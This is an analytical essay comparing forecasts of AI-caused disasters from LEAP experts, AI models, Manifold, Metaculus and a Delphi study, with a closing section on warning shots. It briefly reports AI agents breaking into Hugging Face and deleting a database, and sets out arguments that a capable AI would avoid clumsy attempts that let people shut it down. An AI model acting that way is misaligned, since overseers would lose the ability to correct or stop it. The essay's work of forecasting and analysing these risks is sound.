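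The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from the ninth round of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and an even chance that it would come by 2035.

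Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Several of these are misuse, so 62% is too high as a forecast of accidents alone. If half of the yearly risk came from deliberate attacks, the chance of a major accident by 2050 would be about 38%. The forecast also depends heavily on what counts as "AI-driven", because the Minab strike had killed more than twice the required number of people three months before the survey.

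### From medians to a yearly hazard

To see which timing argument these answers favour, we need to convert them into yearly hazards. A quarter of 62% is 15.5%, and half of it is 31%. The chance that nothing has happened is therefore 84.5% at the end of 2031, 69% at the end of 2035 and 38% at the end of 2050. If the hazard h is constant over n years, the chance of no event shrinks by a factor of (1 − h)ⁿ, so

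h = 1 − (chance of no event at the end ÷ chance at the start)^(1/n)

| Period | Years | No event by the end (experts) | Hazard (experts) | Hazard (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2031 | 5.5 | 84.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 2032 to 2035 | 4 | 69% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 15 | 38% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

Experts gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 2035, assuming it happens at all. Without that assumption, their forecasts reach 50% in about 2044, and the superforecasters' in about 2041.

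The calculation is approximate because the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. For example, three experts might put the overall chance at 20%, 62% and 90%, and the share of that chance falling by 2031 at 50%, 25% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying the medians gives 15.5%, but the experts' own figures for 2031 are 10%, 15.5% and 9%, with a median of 10%. Some respondents may also have counted events after 2050 when they answered the question about dates. If so, the early hazards should be a little higher.

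If the early-timing argument holds for the first severe accident, the hazard should be high now. If the late-timing argument holds, it should be close to zero today and climb steeply once AI acts alone in dangerous places. The experts' forecasts fit neither pattern. A constant hazard of 3.9% a year would also give a 62% chance by 2050. It would put half of that chance before the end of 2035, as the experts did, and 31% of it before the end of 2031, compared with the experts' 25%. The only sign of late timing is therefore a modest rise in the early 2030s. Even that rise shrinks if respondents took "by 2031" to mean the start of the year, because the experts' hazard up to 2031 is then 3.7% a year.

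If use keeps growing, a forecast of a flat hazard assumes that AI becomes safer with experience faster than cars and airliners have. It implies a learning exponent of about 1, which is higher than the long-run values for both.

But forecasters needn't believe in such fast learning, because uncertainty about the hazard can flatten the curve on its own. Someone might think the true hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year and will never change. Their forecast for the first year would be 5.5%. Ten years without an event would be good evidence for the lower figure, so their forecast for the eleventh year would fall to 3.5%, even though they don't expect AI to become any safer. Experts who are unsure how dangerous AI is could likewise expect the danger to grow and still produce the flat forecast in the table.

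The experts are also very unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across the early LEAP questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts behind the 62% median probably include some who expect a disaster within a few years and others who expect none this century.

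### Faster progress moves the risk forward

The panel's written reasons are relevant to timing mainly where they discuss a larger event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute asked how likely this catastrophe was in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

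| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by more than twelve for the years to 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel both said this is because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Their explanation is close to a premise of the argument that serious accidents will come early, that AI use is growing faster than safety practice.

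Supporters of late timing can also cite this result as support, though. People will give a great deal of authority to an AI that can do anything the best humans can, so the rapid scenario also brings forward the autonomy that these supporters think serious accidents require. In the slow scenario, where AI remains an assistant, the yearly hazard is about two and a half times as high between 2031 and 2050 as before 2031. For a given speed of AI progress, the two arguments lead to much the same forecast, and the experts may disagree about dates largely because they disagree about that speed.

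### Forecasts made after July 2026

The survey closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since then, the Forecasting Research Institute has published forecasts made by AI models, which it says are now nearly as accurate as superforecasters' forecasts. One model matched the superforecasters on the institute's own test in July. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecast of four leading models on 10 September for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

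| | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The hazard in the models' forecast rises over time, from 0.01% in the first year to about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030 and nearly 0.3% a year from 2031 to 2050. The forecast risk by 2030 was 1.4 times as high if AI capabilities grew faster than the models predicted in the six months after the forecast.

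The gap between the two rows cannot be attributed to the Hugging Face incident, because the forecasters were different, the questions were only similar, and the four models' own answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. To measure the incident's effect, the institute would have to put the same question to the same people again. LEAP's members do revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports that they expected AI to have a larger impact on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier.

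Some people now give far higher numbers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that there was perhaps a 20% chance that AI systems with the wrong goals would make normal life impossible within a year. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026) notes that Christiano described no specific scenario. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suspects that people produce such figures because there are too many real considerations to keep in mind at once. Christiano's number is 2,000 times the AI models' figure for the next 12 months. Christiano was describing a broader event, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size.

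### Prediction markets and lower thresholds

On Manifold, a website where people bet mostly with play money, traders have been pricing a smaller disaster. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* covers a single event that costs $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. An advanced AI system must have caused the event directly, and it must not have been possible without AI. Ordinary software bugs and falls in share prices don't count, but a cyberattack does if the AI largely ran it. These were the odds in July 2025, when about 70 people had traded:

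| Year | Chance by the end of the year | Chance in that year, if nothing has happened before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 15% (half a year) |
| 2026 | 34% | 22% |
| 2027 | 45% | 17% |
| 2028 | 53% | 15% |
| 2029 | 55% | 4% |
| 2030 | 71% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the traders' odds, which are rough. It makes 2030 eight times as dangerous as 2029, and nobody has a reason to expect that. Each year is a separate bet, and with so little money at stake no one had bothered to make the prices consistent. Without those two years, the hazard is highest at the start and then falls, which fits the early-timing argument. It is also several times higher than LEAP's.

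The 2025 bet was an early test of these odds. The best-known agent accidents of that year, such as the deleted database at Replit, fell far short of $1 billion in damage or 100 deaths. In October 2025, Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, still listed as open a similar question about an AI malfunction before 2032. But an event with a 15% chance usually doesn't happen, so half a year without such an accident is almost no evidence against the traders' odds.

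Metaculus users came to see a major AI accident before 2032 as more likely. Their forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, rose from 75% in January 2025 to 80% in October. For at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, the forecast rose from 25% in December 2024 to 40% in October 2025. If no such event had occurred and users' views of the risk had not changed, that 25% should have fallen to about 22%, because less time remained before the deadline.

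The rules of the Metaculus questions come closest to covering only accidents. According to the essay *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, the AI must behave unexpectedly, and the cause can't be a human order or human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. Excluding negligence could rule out most real accidents, because investigators nearly always find that somebody should have been watching. They would have found this at OpenAI in July 2026.

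The essay also describes a contradiction on Manifold, where traders once gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths and a 55% chance to one with at least 1,000. Any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000, so the first can't be more likely than the second. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each question.

### The Delphi study

A third group of forecasters gave even more alarming answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of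 harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

If companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Even with practical, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put every risk above 5%.

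Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities of the 18 risks as if they were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. With a 10% chance for each, that calculation would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The categories also overlap. A catastrophe caused by an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, even though it would be one event.

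"Catastrophic" is a broad label in this study too. It covers more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in losses or a lasting collapse of democracy or privacy. MIT FutureTech explains that the worst type of harm decided the rating. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and rising unemployment or environmental damage could add up to that amount over five years without an accident.

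### Why the dates differ

| Forecast | Harm required | Does misuse count? | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | Yes | About 16% by 2031, 62% by 2050 |
| Manifold, July 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | If the AI is largely in control | 71% by 2030 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | No | 80% before 2032 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | No | 40% before 2032 |
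| Delphi experts, late 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion or comparable social harm | Yes | 21.5% by 2030 for the highest-rated risk |

The forecasts differ partly because they define a major accident differently. LEAP's threshold for deaths, 50, is the lowest in the table, but its threshold for damage, $100 billion, is 100 times Manifold's. Manifold counts each death as $10 million in damage. At that rate, 50 deaths equal $500 million, or 1/200 of LEAP's damage threshold. A software failure that halted payments for a day and cost $5 billion would meet Manifold's threshold but fall far short of LEAP's.

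Different definitions can't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Any malfunction that meets Metaculus's threshold, by killing 1,000 people or costing $200 billion, would also meet LEAP's, and LEAP counts attacks as well. LEAP's event must therefore be at least as likely, yet Metaculus users gave theirs a 40% chance before 2032 and LEAP's experts gave theirs about 16%. The two groups disagree about how dangerous AI is. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who worry about AI disasters may be overrepresented. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the same may be true of their experts, some of whom nominated themselves.

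There is little evidence about which forecasters to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions they answered in 2022 that had been resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. But skill at predicting events two or three years ahead may not carry over to a disaster that has never happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events on which to base a starting estimate. This objection is weaker for a 50-death accident, because railways, airlines and nuclear plants all had a first disaster. Even so, the historical waits ranged from about 11 to 32 years, which is compatible with nearly every forecast in the table.

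Future outcomes will settle some of this disagreement. The 80% on Metaculus amounts to a hazard of about 23% a year, compared with 3% for LEAP. Five years without an event would be about three times as likely if LEAP's panel is right, although part of that difference comes from Metaculus's lower threshold for damage. But outcomes can't realistically distinguish a hazard of 3% from one of 5%, because even ten years without an event are only 1.2 times as likely at 3%. They will therefore probably never show whether LEAP's experts were right to expect a small rise in the hazard after 2031.

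Repeated surveys are more informative about what would change forecasters' minds. If panel members predicted an earlier accident when agents gained more authority, but did not change their forecasts when ordinary incidents increased, that would show which timing argument they find convincing, but not how often AI systems fail.

### The dispute over warning shots

Some LEAP forecasters doubted that an AI catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to serve as warning shots and prompt governments to adopt protective rules first.

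*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* also predicts that severity will rise gradually, because there are few strict rules on security or on releasing models. It predicts that people will steal, leak or publish powerful AI systems, and that careless or malicious users will cause larger incidents with each generation of systems. With strict rules, the essay argues, there might be no notable incident until an AI was capable enough to get around the safeguards, and that incident could be very large. Better security would then prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings.

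Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), expect much less help from warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the book's website, answers "maybe". They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down, so any disaster that people survive would have to come from a much weaker system.

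Yudkowsky and Soares accept that smaller accidents may come first, but doubt that people would draw the right conclusion from them. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI, companies might say that the world needed better AI for defence. The COVID pandemic, whose origin scientists still dispute, did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a ban would have cost little. Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger may not grow in visible steps, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

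They also doubt that engineers can learn from AI failures as they did from rocket failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. This is a serious objection to the hope that early accidents will make AI safe, but it is too sweeping, since precautions such as separate backups don't require understanding the model. However, accidents with weaker systems can't show whether such precautions would hold against an AI much more capable than the people who designed them.

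Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the world had so far shrugged off the warning signs. The response to the break-ins of 2026 was stronger. By October the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, and OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most advanced models, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Nobody had died, so a warning can evidently have some effect without deaths. But these steps were voluntary and the companies can reverse them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban.

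Governments may also act before a disaster. LEAP's median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block or restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, well before the same experts' likely dates for a major harm event. Experts who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released.

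Preparation could make a warning more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the attacks of September 2001 led to the invasion of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to invade and the attacks gave them the chance. The computer scientist Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard have written a "pre-mortem" of a hypothetical terrorist attack that uses AI to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Casper hopes it will help prevent such an attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed debate afterwards, so that there isn't another.

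The longer AI remains dangerous but clumsy, the more likely a warning of this size is to come in time. On the LEAP experts' figures, the chance of a 50-death or $100 billion event is about 16% by the end of 2031 and 31% by the end of 2035. The experts thought that rapid AI progress would raise the risk. But someone who accepts roughly these odds and expects superintelligence in the early 2030s should expect it to arrive before a disaster on that scale.
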